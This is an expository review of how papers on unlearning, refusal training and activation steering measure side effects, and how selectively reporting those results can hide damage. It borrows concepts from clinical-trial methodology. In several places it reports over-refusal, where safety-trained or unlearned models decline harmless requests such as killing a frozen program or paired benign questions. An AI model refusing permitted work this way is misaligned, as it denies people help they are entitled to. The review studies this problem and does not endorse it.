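# Side-effect evaluation sets in AI safety interventions and the risk of selective outcome reporting

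## What is a side-effect evaluation set, and what is selective outcome reporting?

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model that aims to remove or reduce something unwanted, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon or a readiness to help with fraud. Papers that propose such interventions usually claim that the intervention achieved its aim and that the rest of the model is intact. To support the second claim, the authors compare the changed model with the original on a side-effect evaluation set, which consists of prompts outside the intervention's target. The authors choose both the set and which of its results to report. Selective outcome reporting, a term from clinical trials, means choosing which results to report based on how they came out.

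Unlearning hazardous biology is a good case to begin with. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, assembled multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. They then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, to lose the biological and cyber parts. They also had to show that the model still knew ordinary biology and everything else. Nobody can test everything a model knows, so they relied mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Some of their results, as percentages of correct answers (guessing gives 25):

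| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous biology (the target) | 65.5 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 |

The overall MMLU and college biology scores hardly changed, but the virology score fell to the level of guessing. The paper reported this drop and said that its method "unlearns too much". The method would have looked like a clean success if the paper had reported only the first two scores.

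### Three kinds of intervention

Unlearning removes selected knowledge from a trained model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the ideal result as the model a developer would have got by training from scratch without the unwanted data. The task is to minimise the distance D(p_u, p*) between the unlearned model's output distribution, p_u, and the ideal model's, p*. The unlearned model should therefore reveal as little as possible of the forgotten data and still answer every other question properly. There is no limit to these other questions, so any test can cover only a sample of them. Researchers also usually can't compare their model with p*. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that retraining a large language model is too expensive and that outsiders often have no access to the training data.

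Safety training changes how a model behaves, whether or not it removes the underlying knowledge. The most common form teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which Li and colleagues describe as the main existing safeguard against misuse. This can cause a side effect called over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the word "kill" also appears in questions about murder.

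Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The activations are the long list of numbers that represents the text at each layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as h′ = h + α·n̄·v, where h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is a direction that corresponds to a behaviour such as refusal or conciseness, α sets the strength, and n̄ is a scaling factor that makes strengths comparable between layers. They obtain v by contrasting prompts that express the behaviour with prompts that suppress it. Steering one behaviour tends to change others too. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering a model to be more concise also made it seem less expert.

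Papers in all three literatures claim a large change on the target outcome and a small change on the side-effect set. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026), a recent example, reports close to chance accuracy on hazardous questions and better-preserved MMLU performance than under more aggressive methods. The claim of small side effects needs more evidence than the claim of a large target change, which one good test can establish, because no single test can show that nothing else changed a great deal.

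### The test sets and their names

The forget set is the data or questions whose content the model should lose. Researchers use "retain set" in two senses. Ren and colleagues use it to mean training data. Many unlearning methods minimise L = L_forget + λ·L_retain, where the forget term pushes the model away from the unwanted material, the retain term penalises changes on material it should keep, and λ sets the balance. Thaker and colleagues use "retain set" to mean the questions researchers ask after unlearning to check what the model has kept. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested their models with a forget set and a retain set in this sense.

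The retain training set is used during unlearning to preserve the model's other capabilities, and the retain test set is used afterward to check whether they were preserved. The two should not overlap, because training that preserves the model's behavior on certain texts will make it look undamaged on those texts even if it is damaged elsewhere. In the weapons case, the retain training set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and most of the retain test set came from MMLU. Li and colleagues had also gathered ordinary biology papers, but their method performed better when the retained text was clearly different from the text to be forgotten. They acknowledged that, with Wikitext, the method had no way to identify exactly which biology to keep.

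A near-neighbour test uses harmless material that is close in topic, wording or context to the material the model is meant to forget or refuse. For example, MMLU's virology questions are near neighbours of hazardous biology. One would expect damage here because related knowledge shares representations inside the model. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes severe losses on adjacent harmless tasks when standard methods remove knowledge that has both good and bad uses. *RippleBench* (2025) contains about 353,000 questions on topics at increasing distances from hazardous biology, so researchers can plot how far the damage spreads.

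An over-refusal test serves the same purpose for safety training. The researcher collects harmless requests that look harmful and counts how many the model declines. XSTest is a well-known example, and Ong and colleagues used prompts from its harmless half to test how steering affects refusals.

A general capability benchmark is a broad, fixed test that researchers use to summarize what the model can still do. MMLU is the usual choice. *ICCU* (2026), another unlearning paper, follows the typical practice of pooling MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions into one accuracy figure and using it to detect collateral damage.

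### What trial methodologists mean by selective outcome reporting

A clinical trial also has an intended effect and many possible unintended ones, and investigators normally record far more outcomes than they can fit in an abstract. Trial methodologists therefore want one measure named in advance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, defines the primary outcome as the prespecified outcome that matters most to patients, clinicians and others with a stake in the result. Investigators should also use the primary outcome to calculate how many patients they need. The other outcomes they specify are secondary and can include harms.

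Under the CONSORT standard, an outcome must specify the instrument, the measure for each patient, the way of combining patients and the time of measurement. "Depression" alone therefore doesn't qualify, but "the proportion of patients whose score on a given depression scale had fallen by at least half, eight weeks after randomisation" does. Investigators can settle anything left unspecified after seeing the data, and their choices can greatly change the result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial in which eight definitions of "bleeding" gave odds ratios from 0.23 (a large effect) to 0.94 (almost none).

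The standard definition of outcome reporting bias is the selection of a subset of the recorded variables for publication on the basis of the results. In *Outcome reporting bias in trials*, Kirkham, Altman and colleagues (2018) trace this definition to Hutton and Williamson in 2000. Under it, the investigators must have recorded the variable and treated it as they did in the paper because of its result. "Selective outcome reporting" means nearly the same thing but also covers changes in how prominently a paper presents an outcome.

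Thomas and Heneghan (2022), in *Catalogue of bias*, list the usual forms of selective outcome reporting. Investigators may omit an outcome that came out badly, add an unplanned one because it came out well, demote a disappointing primary outcome to secondary, or report only part of what they analysed.

Partial reporting can hide harm. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) at Oxford illustrates this with an invented blood-pressure drug. Four small trials give figures for adverse events and find no significant increase. The fifth and largest trial states only that there was no significant difference, without giving figures. A reviewer who pools the published figures concludes that the drug is safe, but including the missing ones would have shown a significant increase in harm.

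Methodologists disagree about how much a mismatch between planned and published outcomes proves. Thomas and Heneghan count any difference as selective outcome reporting bias. Prieto and colleagues think it depends on when and why the outcomes changed, whether the authors disclosed the change, and how it relates to the results. Their view seems better. The CONSORT commentary quotes a trial whose primary outcome was death from any cause. During a masked analysis, the trial's monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying overall than expected, too few for a trial of the planned size to give an answer. The steering committee then added another primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart disease. By that account, the treatment's effect played no part in the decision to switch endpoints.

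### Blind spots, averages and selection

Suppose the table on hazardous biology had contained only its top two rows, and the model had still lost its knowledge of virology. That table could have come about in three different ways.

They might never have tested virology, which would be a blind spot. Every evaluation has blind spots, often inherited from the field's usual tests. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, tests for side effects only on instruction following and fluency. Researchers who rely on it alone will not learn whether their steering made the model more likely to help with something dangerous. Unlearning has a similar problem, and *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites evidence that fixed benchmarks, including MMLU, can miss damage altogether.

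Or they might have tested virology without looking at it separately. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, a fall of 29.5 points in one would lower the average by only about half a point, which most readers would take for noise. Clinical trials have the same problem with composite endpoints, which combine several clinical events into one. The FDA, the US drug regulator, advises examining the effects on each component carefully, and the CONSORT commentary recommends that investigators describe every component as a secondary outcome.

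Or they might have seen the 22.9 and dropped the row because of it. Only this is selective outcome reporting in the strict sense.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. If an author planned to report a score for every subject but gave only the overall average after seeing the virology score, the averaging is a form of selective reporting. Kirkham and colleagues allow for this in the grading scheme of ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials), a project that helps reviewers judge missing outcomes. The scheme rates the risk of bias as high if a trial report gives only a pooled count of adverse events and clinicians judge that the investigators probably measured and compared the specific harm in question. Blind spots can also be hard to classify. A researcher who skips a test because a pilot run went badly has acted on a result, while one who skips it on a hunch has not,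 even though the hunch may suit the researcher just as well.

ORBIT assigns a rating of "no risk" of reporting bias when it is clear that the investigators did not measure an outcome. This rating does not make the drug any safer for patients. Similarly, a virologist who uses an unlearned model is equally badly served whether a side effect was never measured or was measured and not reported.

Readers cannot always tell from a published paper whether a missing outcome was never measured or was measured but not reported. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, tested how well reviewers could do this with trials of magnesium for acute asthma. Four trials did not report lung function. When the reviewers wrote to the investigators, they learned that two trials had never measured it and one had measured it and found no significant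 result. The fourth did not reply. The reviewers had classified all three known cases correctly from the reports alone. They did much worse on hospital admission, which eight trials did not report. Their classification was correct for only one, a trial that had measured admissions and found no difference. In three of the others, every patient was already in hospital, so the outcome did not apply, but the reports had not made this clear.

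Kirkham and colleagues credit the ORBIT scheme with high sensitivity, meaning that reviewers who use it seldom miss real cases of bias. The asthma trials are compatible with that, but they illustrate the opposite error, suspecting bias where there was none. The reviewers included two clinicians and knew which outcomes asthma trials normally record, yet they still had to write to the investigators to find out whether their suspicions were right.

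## How do unlearning papers decide what a model should keep?

Researchers who make a model unlearn something decide what it should keep when they choose the retain training set and again when they choose the retain test set. Most take one or both sets from someone else's benchmark, so a few design decisions from 2023 and 2024 still largely determine what the field counts as damage.

### The retain loss, and what happens without it

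In the usual objective, L_forget + λ·L_retain, the researcher picks λ. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) describes λ as controlling how strongly the training retains other knowledge. Nothing in the training protects any knowledge when λ is 0, and the model hardly changes, and so hardly forgets, when λ is very large.

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget term. A language model normally learns by lowering its prediction loss, −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y after question x. Gradient ascent instead raises this loss on the forget set, so that each step makes the unwanted answer less probable. The loss can rise without limit as the probability nears zero, and the steps don't shrink once the model has forgotten the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proved for a simple classifier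 that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a constant rate. They also ran it alone on a chat version of Llama-2-7B. The model's performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero and it began to produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

The obvious fix is to add a retain loss. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests a version called gradient difference, which minimises −L(S_F) + L(S_R), where S_F is the forget set and S_R the retain set. For each forget example, training also draws one retain example at random and makes its correct answer more probable. A variant replaces L(S_R) with a penalty on any difference between the old and new models' predictions on retained text, so it preserves the old model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Both variants did better than gradient ascent alone, but neither was good. Some models still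 wrote gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even when the method used retain data.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes the forget term itself. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β),

where π_θ is the current model's probability for the unwanted answer, π_ref is the original model's, and β is a positive constant. The loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, W = 2π_θ^β/(π_θ^β + π_ref^β). At the start the two probabilities are equal, W is 1, and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 1, by the time the answer has a hundredth of its original probability, W is about 0.02 and the example has almost stopped pulling on the weights. In the simple classifier the drift then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

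NPO's formula uses no retained data, so it slows the damage to the model without anyone specifying what the model should keep. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by adding a retain loss to it. As they raised the weight on that loss from 0 to 5, performance on the material to be kept rose throughout, while forgetting improved up to a weight of about 2 and then got worse. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the fact. For harder tasks they tuned the weight again, to 5 when forgetting half of the data and to 12 when forgetting 90%. A result reported at a single weight therefore shows only one of several possible outcomes, and it depends on the researcher's choice of weight. Researchers also choose when to stop training. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues plot each method at the epoch where its forgetting was best. They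 state this rule openly, but a rule based on how much the model had kept might have picked other epochs.

Li and colleagues used representation misdirection (RMU) to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. RMU changes only three layers, and its losses are computed on activations instead of answers. The forget loss is the squared distance, at one chosen layer, between the model's activations on hazardous text and c·u, where u is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training and c is a constant that sets how large the activations should become. Training therefore makes those activations hard for later layers to use. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and original activations on harmless text, weighted by a constant α.

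RMU needs the retain term because a model that sent every text to c·u, harmless or not, would have a forget loss of zero. The retain term rules that out only for the text it covers, which was Wikipedia articles. The forget text for biology was research papers. Nobody chose what happens to a biology question that resembles neither, because that depends on how the network generalises.

### What the main benchmarks count as kept

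TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is the most elaborate of the early designs. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors were fictitious, the researchers could also train a comparison model without any data about the forgotten ones, which is normally impossible.

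Three sets of questions show what the model has kept, at increasing distances from the forgotten authors: the other invented authors, real authors, and facts about the world. On each set the benchmark takes three measures. One is the probability of the right answer. Another is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order. The last comes from the truth ratio, R, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one; the score is 1 − R, or zero if that is negative. This makes nine numbers between 0 and 1, and "model utility" is their harmonic mean:

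Model utility = 9 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₉)

Maini and colleagues chose it so that a very low score would not disappear in the average. Some invented scores show how far this works:

| Nine scores | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Eight at 0.9, one at 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Eight at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The harmonic mean falls sharply when one score collapses, but it changes very little after a moderate loss. It also doesn't show where the loss fell, so the separate scores are more informative. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the invented authors, ROUGE scores fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts.

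In WMDP, the weapons benchmark, the model should keep its scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Li and colleagues paid special attention to four MMLU subjects close to the hazardous material: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. They chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. MMLU alone would have understated the damage done by SCRUB, an older unlearning method, which lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.1 to 51.2 and its MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.43.

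MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) covers copyrighted and published text, namely the Harry Potter books and BBC News articles. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes its score for preserved utility as the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on a retained set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's designers built the retained set for the books from related material on a Harry Potter fan wiki. The utility score therefore covers material close to the forgotten text and does not test general knowledge.

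RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning) tests methods for removing what a model learned about 200 famous people in ordinary training. It supplies the people's names but no text to forget. The model must still answer questions about each person's "neighbours", which are closely connected people and things, and must keep five general abilities, including reasoning and truthfulness.

### Which benchmarks researchers use

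Thaker and colleagues took their 72 papers from a public list of work on unlearning language models. They found that 82% of the papers had separate forget and retain tests, and that almost half used at least one of five benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, Who's Harry Potter, PKU-SafeRLHF (a collection of safety questions) and the Training Data Extraction Challenge (passages that models can recite). TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Papers that used the five benchmarks received over 80% of the citations. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects its curator's taste, but only a very large bias would overturn the finding that a few test sets dominate.

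Newer benchmarks have not displaced these. Qiu and colleagues reviewed over 180 papers and tabulated 18 benchmarks with the later studies that used each. They list 31 studies for TOFU, 17 for WMDP, 10 for MUSE, 3 for RWKU, and none for eight of the 18. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built *OpenUnlearning*, a common software framework, around TOFU, MUSE and WMDP because these were the three most cited and used benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU "the de facto testbed".

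This practice continued through 2026. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) uses WMDP with Zephyr-7B and MUSE with Llama-2-7B, two models released in 2023. *UnlearningSoup* and *Distinguishable Deletion* both treat MMLU as WMDP's retained set and define the benchmark's measure as accuracy on WMDP and MMLU questions. That definition no longer includes MT-Bench, the test SCRUB failed badly.

Some of the narrowing went against the designers' advice. Li and colleagues warned that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, and Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested only on WMDP. Standard tests still have an advantage, because a researcher who takes the retain questions from TOFU cannot pick easier ones after a bad result, although they can still choose among benchmarks.

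### When the retain set is also the test

TOFU uses the same collection, S_R, in the training loss and in the test, so the model is trained on questions about the other invented authors and then tested on questions from the same set. Dorna and colleagues describe retain sets in general as data that researchers use both to help preserve performance and to assess it. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) also lists the set used for training among the usual tests.

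How much this matters depends on the set-up. Maini and colleagues drew one retain question for each forget question and trained for five epochs. When the model must forget 10% of the authors, there are 400 forget questions, so it trains on at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain questions, as Bushipaka and colleagues point out. When it must forget 1%, the limit is 200 of 3,960, or about 5%. The fault is therefore slight for small deletions but can be serious for large ones. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs, which would double the exposure if they also drew one retain question per forget question. A retain question the model never trained on may still be about an author whose other questions it did train on.

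A simple remedy is to evaluate on data that was not used in unlearning. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reserves 400 of TOFU's non-target items for this, on the grounds that nobody in practice can go through all the data a model should keep. WMDP avoids direct reuse by taking its training text and test questions from different sources. TOFU's standard retain loss also leaves out real authors and world facts, so reuse affects only three of the nine numbers in model utility.

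Maini and colleagues knew that providing a retain set made the TOFU task easier, but they provided one because existing methods were failing even with that help. They write that finding a suitable retain set will be a challenge in real cases, and that a later version of TOFU could forbid using the original retain set.

### How a keyword filter beats TOFU

Thaker and colleagues showed how little a good score on TOFU need involve forgetting. Every question and answer pair in the benchmark concerns one author and nearly always includes the author's full name. They therefore left the model as it was and added a filter. If the full name of a forgotten author appears anywhere in the question or the model's answer, the filter replaces the answer with an apology. They counted an apology as success on the forget set and a correct answer as success on the retain set:

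| Share of authors to forget | Forget set | Retain set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The one failure was a question-answer pair that gave only the author's surname. The filter also scored perfectly on real authors and world facts, because those sets contain no forgotten author's name. It doesn't meet TOFU's standard for forgetting, which requires the model to behave like one that never saw the data, because such a model wouldn't respond with an apology. But the result is strong evidence of a weakness in the side-effect tests. The retain questions are so different from the forget questions that a string search can tell them apart, so they can't be used to test whether a method separates the two in any subtler way.

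WMDP had a similar weakness. A method called ECO trains a classifier to recognise hazardous questions and corrupts the model's input when the classifier flags one. The testing software put a line naming the subject at the top of every question. Harmless subjects from MMLU often had "college" in their names and the hazardous subjects did not, so the classifier relied on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than random guessing.

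Thaker and colleagues say filters can be a sensible product, but they object to the test. When they put a forget question and a retain question into one prompt, ECO and another method that had scored well did much worse on the retain question.

Bae and colleagues have since built a filter on purpose and given it a harder test. Their system refuses any prompt that is close in meaning to an item on a stored list of things to forget. The model's weights never change, so the only knowledge a user can lose is whatever the filter wrongly blocks. To measure that loss, they wrote extra questions that look like the forbidden ones but mean something different, which a keyword search would have much more trouble with.

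### Three ways of being a neighbour

A harder retain test needs questions near the forgotten material. Bushipaka and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "near", which they illustrate with Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian born in Florence.

- Direct neighbours are things with a stated link to the target. If the model must forget that Varchi was born in Florence, facts about Florence are direct neighbours.
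- Indirect neighbours share a field, period or theme with the target but have no link to it. Petrarch and Leonardo Bruni are examples.
- Syntactic neighbours share only the form of the question. "When was Donald Trump born?" resembles "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", and unlearning one may disturb the answer to the other.

TOFU includes indirect neighbours (its other authors) but no direct ones, while RWKU includes direct neighbours but no indirect ones. A method can therefore look harmless on either benchmark while doing damage that the other would have detected. Some datasets try to include both kinds, but they count two things as directly linked only if their Wikipedia pages link to each other. For example, Varchi's page links to Florence's, but Florence's does not link back, so Florence is left out of the retain set even though it is an obvious place to look for damage.

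The choice of neighbours also affects how well a model forgets. Bushipaka and colleagues made a model unlearn 20 little-known people, taken from an existing dataset, using different retain training sets. They tested every resulting model on the same 738 questions, which covered direct neighbours, indirect neighbours and general knowledge. With both gradient difference and NPO, forgetting was weaker when the training set contained indirect neighbours rather than direct ones. They recommend a mixture. Twenty people and one 8-billion-parameter model are limited evidence for a general rule, but keeping the test fixed while the training set varies is plainly right, because otherwise the results would not be comparable.

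### Is lost virology damage?

All these designs depend on someone being able to say which knowledge a model should forget and which it should keep. This is easy for TOFU, because the researchers invented the facts and assigned each to one side, but it is often harder with real knowledge. Qiu and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget the Harry Potter books should also forget what wikis and blogs say about them. MUSE treats fan-wiki material as knowledge to keep, though a publisher might well disagree with that choice.

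The most important example is the treatment of virology when removing bioweapons knowledge. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three bands. They want the model to keep general biology but lose expert-level virology, such as methods for reconstructing viruses, because it is a precursor to the third band, making weapons. Yet their tests of what the model should keep include MMLU's virology questions, and after unlearning, the model did no better than guessing on them. Li and colleagues judged those questions to be introductory, so they counted the loss as a fault in their method.

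The formal ideal of a model trained without the unwanted data doesn't settle whether the lost virology knowledge counts as damage, because WMDP's forget texts may or may not have been in Zephyr's training data. If they were, a model trained without them would probably know somewhat less virology, so unlearning should cause part of the loss. Otherwise, the ideal model is the original one and every lost point is damage. Thaker and colleagues argue more generally that effective unlearning ought to lower the retain score when retain questions depend on the forgotten data. They see the same ambiguity in RWKU, where the baseline methods could not do well on the forgotten people and their neighbours at once. Those methods may be poor, or doing well on both may be impossible.

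For hazardous knowledge, it is better to judge which virology is dangerous, whether or not the model learned it from a particular paper. By that standard Li and colleagues' verdict seems correct, since a model that can only guess has lost a good deal of knowledge that no biosecurity expert would want to hide. A fall from 52% to 45% would have been much harder to classify. They also propose that developers give approved users, such as virology researchers, the original model, which accepts some of the loss as a consequence of the method. Unless researchers say beforehand which virology questions the model must still answer, they can call a loss like this either damage or successful forgetting after seeing its size.

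## How much damage do the usual tests of unlearned models miss?

Li and colleagues could see that RMU had wiped out the model's knowledge of virology because MMLU includes a virology exam, but most of what a model knows has no dedicated exam. Since 2024 several groups have therefore built tests for losses that MMLU and the standard retain sets don't show. Some use ordinary exam questions that mention the forgotten topic, and others look for failures much further from that topic.

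A low score on such a test counts as damage only if the unlearning caused it. Strange wording or a distracting preface can lower any model's score, so the relevant figure is the gap between the unlearned and original models' scores on the same questions. Headline figures sometimes omit the original model's score.

### A virus among the wrong answers

Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19, and left the question and the right answer unchanged. The name appears often in the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning. If anything, this should make the questions easier, because a virus is an absurd answer to most questions about law or astronomy. They left out 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the absurd option might have become correct.

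The original Zephyr-7B generally scored higher on the altered exam. After RMU, the model's score on that exam fell by about 28 points across MMLU and by nearly 30 in college biology, which left it close to guessing. A variant of RMU with adversarial training, meant to make the forgetting more robust, scored below guessing in every category tested. On the unaltered exam, both versions had scored close to the original.

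The same change to the questions did not lower the original model's score, so the drop can't be explained by language models' general sensitivity to wording. RMU trains a model to move its activations towards a fixed random target when it reads hazardous text. A word that is common in that text may be enough to cause the same shift, even in a question about something else.

People sometimes ask about two things at once. Thaker and colleagues tested this by putting pairs of TOFU questions in a single prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should still know. In the example they print, a model trained without the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first question and got the second one right.

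The unlearned models failed at this. One, trained through preference optimisation to decline questions on the forget set, declined both questions. ECO, which corrupts prompts its classifier flags, answered both correctly and so leaked the fact it was supposed to hide. Over the whole test, both methods tended to refuse everything, which is why pairing lowered their scores on the retain questions so much. Gradient ascent scored about the same with or without pairing, but its answers were worse to begin with, so a test using only single questions would have ranked it last of the three.

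### A hazardous question first

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, give this kind of loss a name and a definition. Let s(f, x, y) be the score of model f on a harmless question x whose answer is y. Ordinary utility, U_ret, is the average of s over harmless questions. Forget-adjacent utility, U_adj, is the average after a transformation T(x; c) has added some context c from the forgotten domain without changing the question or its answer. The drop is

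Δ_adj = U_ret − U_adj.

They measure U_adj in three ways, two of which they took from earlier papers. One alters an MMLU question by adding material from the forgotten domain, much as Thaker and colleagues did. Another places a WMDP question in front of an MMLU question and marks only the answer to the second. The last puts a short cue in front, which is either harmless or close to hazardous biology. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, as percentages of correct answers averaged over ten runs:

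| Model | MMLU | Altered question | After a hazardous question | After a hazardous cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

In the opening figure of Ling and colleagues, the RMU model scores 56.4 on MMLU and 29.4 when a hazardous question comes first, a fall of 27 points. This fall, like Δ_adj, compares the unlearned model with itself, so part of it could be distraction. But the original model loses only 2.2 points to the same preface (first row), so distraction explains little of the fall. Compared with the original model, unlearning lowered the score by 1.6 points on plain MMLU and by 26.4 points after a hazardous question. The loss also appeared when the models wrote out their answers instead of choosing a letter.

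The usual test would have detected damage in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, because RMU lowered its plain MMLU score from 72.9 to 57.3. When the test questions followed a hazardous question, RMU lowered the score further, from 73.0 to 44.5. Plain MMLU therefore missed a little under half of the damage in Qwen3-8B, compared with almost all of it in the older model.

The size of the loss also depends heavily on the probe. Zephyr with RMU lost 26.4 points after a full hazardous question, 8.5 on altered questions and 2.9 after a cue. Thaker and colleagues found a much larger loss on altered questions, 28 points, using the same base model and a similar alteration to the same exam. The two groups altered the questions differently and used different RMU runs. Nobody has worked out which difference matters, so neither number should be quoted as a fixed property of RMU.

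The most telling experiment in the paper concerns the new method, RA². Training pulls the model's activations on forget text towards nearby activations from harmless text, where RMU pushes them in an arbitrary direction. Ling and colleagues also ran a version with the sign reversed, so that the training pushed the activations away:

| Version | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
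| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull towards harmless text | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Push away from it | 29.5 | 57.1 | 24.0 |

Judging by the first two columns, which most papers on WMDP report, the versions forget equally well and the second retains slightly more of its other knowledge. But the second scores 19 points lower on harmless questions that follow a hazardous one. The adversarial variant of RMU showed a similar reversal on Zephyr, where it scored higher than plain RMU on MMLU but lower on all three adjacent tests. On Qwen3-8B, however, it scored higher than plain RMU on all four tests.

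Asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model answered "chlorophyll". When the same question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity, the model produced a few words and then a string of repeated letters. One could argue that a model should be wary after reading a question about pathogens, but the unlearned models' responses don't resemble caution. RA², whose designers chose the tests on which it wins, handled that example correctly, but its score after a hazardous question was still 13.7 points below the original model's.

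### Neighbours in meaning, grammar and wording

Both groups included the forgotten topic in the prompt. A model can also lose knowledge of related subjects, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset called SUITE to test how far such losses reach. SUITE lists 25 facts that the model should forget on each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

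The questions the model should still answer are sorted into 16 tiers, from 0 (closest in meaning to the forgotten topic) to 15 (furthest). For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia and its loss, then other accidents and other space missions. Tiers 11 to 15 never appear in training.

Two further probes use questions that resemble the forgotten one in structure or wording, regardless of meaning. The syntactic probe uses questions with a similar sentence structure. If the model must forget how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, it must still know how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. The lexical probe keeps a word and changes the context, for example by asking for the depth of the Challenger Deep, a part of the ocean floor.

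Peleg and colleagues used SUITE to check an older style of evaluation. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger disaster with a narrower training set, modelled on an earlier dataset, whose retain questions came only from tiers 1 to 5. The earlier dataset tests retention on the training questions themselves. They ran that test and then asked new questions:

| Questions | Original | NPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
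| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–5, used in training | 27.7 | 76.5 | 44.9 | 26.1 |
| Tiers 1–5, held out | 36.0 | 20.8 | 13.6 | 37.6 |
| Tier 0 | 44.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiers 6–15 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 18.8 | 44.8 |
| Same grammar, other subject | 36.0 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 34.0 |
| Same word, other context | 70.0 | 58.0 | 42.0 | 56.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 85.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 |

After NPO, the model scored 49 points higher than the original on the older test of related topics, but 15 points lower on held-out questions from the same tiers. The original's scores are needed because it did better on the held-out questions than on the training questions, so simply subtracting 20.8 from 76.5 would mean very little.

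NPO and gradient difference both trained on the correct answers to the retain questions and evidently memorised them. RMU's retain term only keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, so RMU did not get the same gain. Testing on the retain training set, which TOFU's design encourages, therefore changed the sign of the result in this case.

General knowledge held up well under NPO and RMU, but tier 0 scores collapsed under every method, including Peleg and colleagues' own JensUn++, which scored zero on that tier when trained on the narrower data. RMU's other scores look good, but the model had barely forgotten anything. For each of the 25 facts about the disaster, at least one phrasing of the question still drew out the answer. Because a method that barely changes a model will also do little damage, a retention score is informative only alongside a forgetting score from an equally thorough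 test.

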